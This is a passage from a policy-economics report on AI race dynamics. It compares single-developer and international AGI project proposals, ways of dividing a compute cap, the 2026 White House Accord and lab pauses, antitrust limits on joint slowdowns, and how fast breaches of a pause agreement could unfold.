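A national monopoly would also have foreign rivals. If the United States and China each had one developer and the two were evenly matched, they would behave like two labs in the model, with a 53 percent chance of catastrophe. That assumes the prize is no larger than in a contest between companies. If winning were worth almost everything the two countries stood to gain, the hurdle would rise from 5 to about 8 percent a month, and they would race almost as hard as Gan's three companies.

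### Who would own it?

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes one option, a listed company called "AGI Corp" that buys up its competitors. The government would waive competition law and could restrict rivals' access to chips. People and governments around the world could buy shares, perhaps up to 20 percent for any one country. The American government would promise not to nationalise the company, though it could still stop unsafe development. Bostrom takes no position on whether one company would be better than several.

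Wide ownership would make the company take more of the danger into account, because its shareholders would suffer in a catastrophe. If everyone held an equal share, the company would have reason to consider everyone's losses. But the richest 1 percent of people own almost half of the world's wealth, so shareholders' votes would be far from equal.

A government could own the developer instead. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended racing to artificial general intelligence through a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Katzke and Futerman (2024) oppose this recommendation in *The Manhattan Trap*. Such a project would be a monopoly only if the law also closed the private labs or merged them into it.

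Belfield proposes a partnership among the United States, its allies and AI companies. It would begin with a pilot project, attract more investment if the pilot succeeded, and later absorb the remaining frontier projects. He bases his case partly on cost, estimating in 2024 that by 2030 one training run might need tens of millions of H100-equivalents and 5 gigawatts of power, which only the richest companies and states could afford.

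Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose a more ambitious plan in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. Their consortium would be the only institution allowed to train a model with more than 10²⁴ calculations. That limit was already strict, since GPT-4, released the same year, took about 20 times as many by Belfield's figures. The consortium would first build models no stronger than existing ones, and would continue only if it could prove them safe. *Taking control* (2023) recommends the same consortium and relies on a global compute cap to keep it out of a race. Hausenloy and colleagues do not discuss whether governments would agree to any of this.

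*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, starts from what governments might accept. It proposes nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52 percent of the project, and the other eight would together hold 15 percent. The project would hire one or more existing companies to do the work. Other countries, including China, could join later.

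| Developer | Owner | Whom it excludes | How exclusion works | Who gets the benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merged company (Bostrom) | Shareholders worldwide | Rival companies | Takeovers and limits on rivals' chips | Shareholders, and the public through taxes |
| National project | One government | Private labs at home, if the law closes them, and all foreigners | Domestic law, secrecy and export controls | Mainly that country |
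| Allied partnership (Belfield) | The United States, allies and companies | Developers outside the partnership | Control of advanced chips | Members first, with wider sharing as an aim |
| MAGIC (Hausenloy and colleagues) | Member states | Every other developer of advanced AI | A worldwide ban, enforced by cloud companies and chip controls | All member states |
| Intelsat for AGI (Forethought) | Mostly the nine founders | Other frontier developers in member countries | A ban on unapproved large training runs, and loss of AI trade for countries that refuse to stop their own | Investors, and all countries that comply |

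An exclusive right allows its holder to slow down but does not require it to. MAGIC's rules would hold it back until it had proof of safety. Forethought would instead have its project fund training runs three to ten times larger than otherwise, to get far enough ahead that it could pause later. By Gan's formula, ten times the compute would make research about three times as fast. Forethought accepts that AGI would arrive earlier in exchange for more control over the final stages. That would be a poor trade if a foreign rival kept up or the project's leaders chose not to pause.

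### What Intelsat shows

Forethought named its proposal after Intelsat, which the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to run a satellite communications system. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States could have built the system alone but chose to share it, partly to win influence in developing countries. The United States began with 60.1 percent of the votes, though important decisions also needed votes from other members. Intelsat's satellites covered every continent within five years, and the organisation kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for over a decade.

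Intelsat shows that a country in the lead may give up some control when partners have something to offer. Partners would have more to offer in AI because the United States depends on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories for its chips.

The Intelsat case is weaker evidence that exclusion works against a determined rival. The Soviet Union was behind in satellite communications and had little reason to build an international system, since most of its long-distance calls were domestic. Its rival network, launched in 1971, stayed small. China has much stronger reasons to build frontier AI than the Soviet Union had to build an international satellite system. Intelsat's members also initially agreed not to set up separate regional systems, but they relaxed that rule in 1973, and regional systems became serious competitors in the 1980s. Armed forces had their own satellites throughout.

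Forethought tries to give countries outside the project a reason to stop training frontier models. Those that stopped would receive cheap access to the project's AI, permission to trade in AI products and part of a 10 percent stake reserved for them. But China would have to stop its own research while the United States held most of the votes. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan partly over a similar imbalance.

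### Would a state project make rivals race harder?

Supporters of a national project often argue that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman accept this for the sake of argument and conclude that it makes racing self-defeating. If one country could soon make every other country's nuclear deterrent useless, its rivals would see the project as a threat to their survival. They would have to keep pace or use espionage, cyberattacks or strikes on data centres and chip factories to stop it.

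A country could avoid this danger only if its rivals didn't understand the stakes, didn't know about the project, or believed they could still win. Rivals who didn't understand the stakes would not be racing, and a project of that scale would be very hard to keep secret. A long lead would give a sole developer time to test its systems, but it could also persuade a rival that an attack was its last chance. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

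Katzke and Futerman call the situation a trust dilemma, in which each country would rather hold back but will race if it expects the other to. Suppose a country gets a payoff of 4 if both hold back, 3 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. It does better by holding back only if it thinks its rival is more than 50 percent likely to do the same. A public announcement of a Manhattan Project for AI would make China think American restraint less likely, even if the American government privately planned to go slowly. If racing alone were worth 5, a country would race whatever it expected its rival to do, so trust would not help. The situation would then be a prisoner's dilemma, which is how supporters of a race tend to see it.

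The argument depends on AI producing a sudden military leap. If AI improved armies gradually, rivals could keep up and would have less reason to attack, though the case for a crash programme would be weaker too. A private company with the same lead as a government project could also alarm other countries, though Bostrom argues that it would provoke them somewhat less because they could buy shares in it. He concedes that shares would not currently be enough to make them give up their own projects.

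Katzke and Futerman prefer a verified agreement that no country will build superintelligence. They believe inspectors could easily tell a superintelligence project from civilian AI. That seems optimistic, because both could run on the same chips.

### Power in one place

A developer without competitors might also become too powerful at home. Katzke and Futerman argue that a system able to defeat foreign armies would give the people controlling it unprecedented power over their own country. Racing increases this danger because the project must be quick and secret, which leaves little room for public debate. The original Manhattan Project is a worrying precedent for such secrecy. Bostrom notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew it existed, and that Harry Truman, then vice president, learned of it only after President Roosevelt's death.

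Forethought replies that several democracies would watch one another more closely than one government would watch itself. Half of the project's data centres would be outside the United States, and leaders of every founding country could shut down any of them with a kill switch. The project would encrypt its models and split them among the founders, two thirds of whom would have to agree before anyone could use them.

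The voting rules might not stop the United States from making major decisions alone. These decisions need two thirds of the votes, and the United States has 52 percent. But companies may buy some of the 23 percent set aside for later investors, and their shares carry no votes. If companies bought all of it and only the remaining 77 percent counted, the United States would have 52 of the 77, just over two thirds. Forethought's summary also requires the consent of two thirds of the founders, which would prevent this, but its draft treaty leaves out that condition.

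Even good rules might fail once the project succeeded. Forethought's earlier report on Intelsat leaves open whether the other members could enforce their agreement against a country that had gained a decisive advantage. Forethought still tentatively prefers an international project to the alternatives, but concentration of power is one of its main reasons for doubting that the project would be better than well-regulated private companies.

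The developer's own charter may not restrain it either. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and tried to keep its investors from directing its decisions. Agafonow and Pérez (2026) compare its ownership rights with those of an ordinary nonprofit corporation and conclude that these protections failed. They see AI as a commons problem in which developers add something harmful to a shared resource, as polluters do, rather than deplete it, as fishermen do. They propose controlling critical chips as tightly as uranium and allowing only authorised labs to have them. Someone outside the labs would then have to decide which labs qualified.

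### One safety programme and one target

A single developer may learn about safety more slowly than several labs trying different methods. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that MAGIC could consist of up to nine coordinated labs, each with its own scientific direction. Gan's figures suggest that a monopoly would still be safer than a race, despite the slower learning, if it did slow development. In them, a sole developer makes the same choice as labs under a common rule. If safety research were a quarter less productive, the chance of catastrophe under that rule would rise from 5.8 percent to 7.4 percent, still far below the 75 percent for three racing labs.

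The model assumes that safety research produces useful knowledge at a predictable rate. It does not cover the case where a sole developer trusts a flawed safety method because no independent lab has tested it. Separate teams within the developer, or outside evaluators, would help only if their findings could stop the project.

Putting all frontier work in one organisation also makes it a more valuable target for thieves. But one project would be easier to protect than many companies, and Belfield reported in 2024 that no AI company's security was likely to stop criminal gangs, let alone foreign intelligence agencies. MAGIC would keep its computers off the internet, divide its researchers into separate groups and forbid them to work on similar projects after they left. The Manhattan Project, which Hausenloy and colleagues cite as a precedent, was kept secret from the public with as many as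 130,000 workers, but Soviet spies inside it passed information about the bomb to Moscow.

Sharing the benefits conflicts with security too. MAGIC might discover how to get today's capabilities from much smaller models, which would be easier to understand. But anyone who applied the same method to the largest models could make them far more powerful. Hausenloy and colleagues therefore propose checking research before sharing it, even with member countries. If such a method leaked, the race could resume, and the sole developer might not know it had a rival.

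## Who would receive the rights, and would the holders keep the agreement?

A government that wanted a single developer at the frontier would have to choose which one. If it instead let several labs share a capped total, it would have to divide that total among them, and each lab would lobby for the formula that gave it the largest share.

### Four ways to divide a cap

Suppose labs A, B and C own 50, 30 and 20 units of compute, and the government will issue 60 permits for capability research. The table shows how many permits each lab would get. For the safety row, suppose also that evaluators have scored the labs 2, 3 and 5.

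| Method | A | B | C | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfathering | 30 | 18 | 12 | Rewards labs for building more before the count |
| Equal shares | 20 | 20 | 20 | Rewards companies for splitting up |
| Shares tied to safety scores | 12 | 18 | 30 | Depends on the evaluators' judgment |
| Auction | Depends on bids | Depends on bids | Depends on bids | Favours the richest lab |

If labs can trade permits, the first allocation mainly decides who gets the money, as in the earlier example of two labs. If they cannot trade, it also decides who does the research.

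Existing companies usually accept grandfathering most readily because it disturbs their positions least. But if the labs expect the government to count their compute at the end of next year, each has a reason to add more before then. If C alone adds 10 units, it will own 30 of 110 and receive 16.4 permits instead of 12. If A alone adds 10 units, it will receive 32.7 instead of 30. If all three expand by a fifth, each gets the same number of permits as before, and the industry has 20 more units to race with until the cap takes effect. Chips would serve the same purpose as tickets in the earlier lottery, but less would be wasted because labs can use the extra chips for other work.

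The government could allocate rights by the compute each lab had at a past date, as scallop managers did with boats, so that no lab could gain a larger share by building more. But if compute doubles every six months, the industry had only a quarter of its present compute a year ago, and a lab that has grown faster than its rivals since then would object.

Equal shares are simple to calculate but depend on how a lab is defined. If A split into two companies, there would be four shares of 15 permits, and A's owners would hold 30 instead of 20. Allocating permits by safety score would make labs compete at something useful, though some of their effort would go into pleasing the evaluators. An auction raises public revenue and doesn't reward past growth, but a lab may bid more to keep permits from a rival. For a scheme within one country, frequent auctions with a limit on each lab's purchases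 probably have the fewest faults.

### Why oil companies could not agree on shares

American oil producers had a similar problem. Oil flows underground towards whichever well lowers the pressure, and the law gave it to whoever pumped it out. Companies with neighbouring leases on one field therefore drilled too many wells and pumped too fast, which wasted the field's natural pressure and left recoverable oil underground. The remedy was unitisation, in which one company runs the whole field and the leaseholders divide the proceeds in fixed shares.

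Wiggins and Libecap (1985), in *Oil Field Unitization*, asked why companies so often failed to agree to run a shared oil field as a single unit when they knew it would be profitable. Everyone could see how much oil a lease had produced, but estimates of how much was left came from each company's own geologists, and the other companies did not trust them. In the seven cases they studied, negotiations took four to nine years. The Slaughter field in west Texas ended up as 28 separate units, whose operators spent $156 million on 427 wells along the boundaries to keep oil from moving between units.

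Suppose two companies would earn a total of 80 by racing and 120 by cooperating. If one expects to earn 65 by racing and the other expects 60, they will demand a total of at least 125 to cooperate. No division of 120 satisfies both, even though cooperating would earn them 50% more than racing.

Timing and law strongly affected whether owners formed units. In *The Influence of Private Contractual Failure on Regulation* (1985), Libecap and Wiggins report that units covering a whole field produced 82 percent of Wyoming's oil in 1975, 38 percent of Oklahoma's and 20 percent of Texas's. Much of Wyoming's oil lay under federal land, where the government encouraged companies to form units before drilling had shown who held the best lease. Oklahoma, unlike Texas, let a large majority of owners force the rest to join.

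Labs can count one another's chips fairly well, but they can't see one another's algorithms or unreleased models. A lab that believed it was close to a breakthrough would reject a share based on chips, just as an oil company rejected a share based on past output. The best time to agree was before anyone knew who was ahead. That time has passed, but a legislature could still do what Oklahoma did and impose terms on the labs that hold out.

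No legislature can impose terms on the United States and China, so they would have to agree on how to divide the rights between them. Parrack estimates that the United States has nine times as much compute as China, so a division by present compute would give it 90 percent. If China expected to reach a third of the two countries' total compute within the life of the agreement, it would want about 33 percent, and the two claims would add up to 123 percent. Shares that changed on a fixed schedule would narrow the gap, but the two governments would have to agree on how fast China's share of compute was likely to grow.

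### What one careful lab can achieve

A lab that cannot get its rivals to agree could still slow down on its own. Gan calculates what would happen if one of three labs cut its capability research while the other two chose the share that suited them best. All three start at 50 percent, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe.

| The careful lab's research share (percent) | Its rivals' share (percent) | Chance of catastrophe (percent) | Chance if the same limit bound all three (percent) | Part of the common rule's gain achieved (percent) |
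|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 35 | 57 | 6 | 27 |
| 5 | 44 | 65 | 40 | 28 |
| 10 | 46 | 68 | 52 | 30 |

The first row shows the pace that the three labs would choose together. By Gan's formulas, if one lab adopted that pace alone, its chance of leading the market would fall from 33 percent to about 1 percent. Its expected payoff would fall by about a fifth, even after counting its better odds of surviving, while each rival's payoff would more than double.

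Rivals do not always slow down when one lab does. With three labs, if one slows down slightly, the others do the same only if the prize for leading is more than three times the value of the business each lab would have whoever wins. If the prize is smaller than that, they speed up. In Gan's main scenario, the prize is exactly three times that value, so a slight slowdown by one lab has no effect on its rivals.

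In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, describes another way for one company to influence the rest. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice drew them to Anthropic, and he says those companies soon become much more interested in the practice. Gan's model does not include this effect. The effect seems likely to work for practices that are easy to adopt, such as publishing a test, but a rival would need a stronger reason to give up months of its lead. Amodei also acknowledges that a leading lab has the most influence on its rivals but speeds up the whole field by being ahead.

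### What the White House Accord commits companies to

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, each company agreed to four measures:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking other systems.
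2. An internal team that makes sure these controls work.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet to set safety standards. The text leaves open whether Congress should later write the measures into law. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor and no single testing method. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no formal means of enforcement, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the chief executives of Microsoft and AMD and the founder of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign.

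None of the four measures limits how fast a company may develop AI, so each lab would gain as much from speeding up as before. Gan finds that the Accord would therefore not slow the race in his model. Audits could still make labs put more effort into safety. But if they led every lab to raise the share of compute it uses for safety from 5 to 25 percent, racing labs would put all their remaining compute into capability research and leave none for customers. The chance of catastrophe would still fall, but far less than under a limit on speed.

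### Pauses and proposals in late 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models to work on safety and security. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* reports that OpenAI believed the pause came at a "real competitive cost" and did not know whether its rivals followed comparable standards.

Anthropic then delayed pre-training, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage of Amodei's essay in which he explains that the company postponed the start for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted to improve the model's alignment and protect the weights better, and no incident prompted the decision. Smaller research projects continued, according to UA.News' *A six-week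 pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Dozens of engineers had already moved from capability work to safety and security, and more than 100 other employees were following them.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check the original date or the new one, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. The company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock-market listing. The newsletter concedes that a false statement there would carry legal risk, so the company probably did postpone something.

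Under Gan's formulas, if one of his three labs reached the end of the takeoff period six weeks late, its chance of leading the market would fall from 33.3 to about 30.9 percent, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 74 percent. If all three were six weeks late, the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 72 percent and no lab's chance of leading would change. A lab that delays one training run by six weeks may reach the end of the period less than six weeks late, since its other research continues.

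Both companies published proposals for the whole industry on November 30. Amodei wants a federal law with five parts: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators embedded in each company, limits on AI systems improving their successors, and limits on the pace of the frontier. According to UA.News, the fourth part would bar a lab from using a much stronger new model to build later ones for the first 60 to 90 days, and a federal agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has already adopted a 14-day version. For the fifth part, Congress could limit the compute that labs use for capability research or bar models above a set capability level until the lab had suitable safeguards. Amodei prefers the second option.

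*People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI, proposes limits on how much more capable AI may become than people. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of thresholds. OpenAI suggests basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model's prediction of the next word is about as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely words. OpenAI's chief scientist has acknowledged that labs calculate perplexity differently, which makes their figures hard to compare.

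| Measure | What it restricts | Whom it binds | Who can lift it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's September pause | Training and evaluating its most capable models | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's delay | Pre-training its next model | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's 14-day rule | Using a new frontier model for capability research | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Amodei's proposed law | Using new models to build stronger ones, and passing capability thresholds without safeguards | Frontier developers under American law, if Congress passes it | A federal agency |
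| OpenAI's proposed standards | Passing capability thresholds without safeguards | Labs that agree to them | OpenAI names nobody |

Only Amodei's law would bind a rival that did not want to slow down, and it would not apply to labs in China. The Trump administration has repeatedly rejected sweeping federal legislation. Under capability thresholds, labs would still race to finish their safeguards, because the first to satisfy the regulator could move ahead of the others. That would be better than the present race if the regulator can tell good safeguards from hasty ones. A limit on research compute would slow every lab even if no one could judge its safeguards.

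### When is slowing down together illegal?

Labs that agree to pause together may break competition law, although a lab can pause alone without anyone's permission. The Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements between rivals, such as price-fixing, without considering any benefits. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. A customer who wanted better models might describe a cap on research as an agreement between rivals to hold back their products, even though the labs would call it a safety standard.

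Authorities have acted against carmakers for similar agreements. In 1969 the American government sued the largest ones for conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled the case that year. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW 875 million euros for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning exhaust beyond what the law required.

Those agreements made the public less safe, whereas a pact among labs would aim to make it safer. But American courts may not accept safety as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had barred its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court held that defendants cannot justify a restraint on competition by arguing that competition itself is harmful. Labs defending a joint slowdown would make almost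 the same argument.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers some protection. Courts have to judge qualifying research ventures and standard-setting work by the rule of reason, and partners who notify the government in time risk paying only actual rather than triple damages. But the act's definition of a joint venture leaves out most agreements that restrict the partners' other research. The act could therefore protect labs that developed a safety test together, but probably not labs that agreed to do less capability research. Gan thinks his results support treating a research limit differently from an agreement on prices or output, though the results do not show that an exemption would be harmless.

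If Congress set the limit itself, labs would be obeying a law instead of making an agreement. Congress could also exempt a pact from antitrust law, and the Defense Production Act already gives companies an antitrust defence when they follow a voluntary agreement that the government has sponsored and reviewed for national defence. Informal encouragement protects companies much less. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), the Supreme Court held that officials' tacit approval of an oil price scheme gave the companies no immunity. Trump's signature on the Accord would therefore probably not protect labs that used its meetings to agree on a speed limit.

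### Would the leaders use the rules to shut others out?

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually obtain the regulation they want and that it mainly benefits them, which economists call regulatory capture. In 2025, David Sacks accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture by spreading fear about AI. Critics raised further objections in October 2026, when a draft bill that Anthropic had promoted in Congress leaked, and one of the company's lobbyists promised to revise it. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, has also warned that companies could use safety concerns to win rules that work as an anti-competitive "moat".

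According to UA.News, the economist Alex Tabarrok replies that regulatory capture usually happens slowly and out of sight, while the argument over AI rules is public and much of the public distrusts the industry. That makes capture harder now, but the public may lose interest in the years after a law passes, and the companies will keep lobbying.

The design of a rule is a better guide to whom it would favour than the motives of its supporters. Suppose every developer must spend $50 million a year on audits. That would take half a percent of the budget of a lab with $10 billion, but half the budget of a newcomer with $100 million. A cap on research compute that applied only above a high threshold would restrict the leaders first and would not affect the newcomer until it reached the threshold. Free permits based on past compute would favour the leaders, who would be given what newcomers had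 to buy. A government could instead sell permits for short periods and set some aside for new entrants.

Any scheme that worked would still involve some exclusion. In Gan's model, a fourth lab makes the race more dangerous, so limiting entry protects the public as well as the existing labs' profits. The critics' concern is strongest where the existing labs are protected from new entrants without having to slow down themselves.

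### How long would a breach take?

Two countries that agreed to stop capability research would each keep their chips, and they would go on adding more unless the agreement also covered chips. Gan examines how detection, response time and the cost of monitoring affect such agreements in a companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026). The formula for research speed in his model of the labs is enough to show why time matters. The table assumes that compute keeps doubling every six months during the pause, and that a country which breaks the agreement puts half of its compute into capability research.

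| Length of pause before the breach | Months to finish the takeoff if the pause began at the start | Months to finish if the pause began halfway up the capability scale |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 2.9 |
| 1 year | 11 | 1.5 |
| 2 years | 6.5 | 0.8 |
| 3 years | 3.6 | 0.4 |

Suppose inspectors need three months to confirm a breach and the other government needs three more to respond. If the pause began at the start of the takeoff, they would have time to spare after one year and almost none after two. After three years, the country that cheated would finish before anyone responded. If the pause began halfway up the scale, the response would come too late even after one year.

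The agreement would therefore have to tighten its inspections over time, or limit the number of chips as well as their use. If neither country added compute during the pause, the time needed after a breach would stay at 18 months, or 2.9 months from the halfway point. A limit on chips is also easier to verify, since inspectors can count new data centres without learning what runs inside them. But more efficient algorithms would shorten these times even if the number of chips stayed fixed.

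The threatened response also has to hurt the country that cheats. If the other country can only resume its own research, the cheating country keeps whatever lead it gained before it was discovered. A government that still controlled the supply of advanced chips could also cut off its rival's access to them, which is one reason to keep export controls during negotiations. Amodei wants the United States to keep them while it seeks coordination with China on safety. He also welcomes the hotline on AI incidents that the two governments agreed to set up in September 2026. The hotline could help them tell an accident from an attack, but it doesn't let either side count the other's chips.
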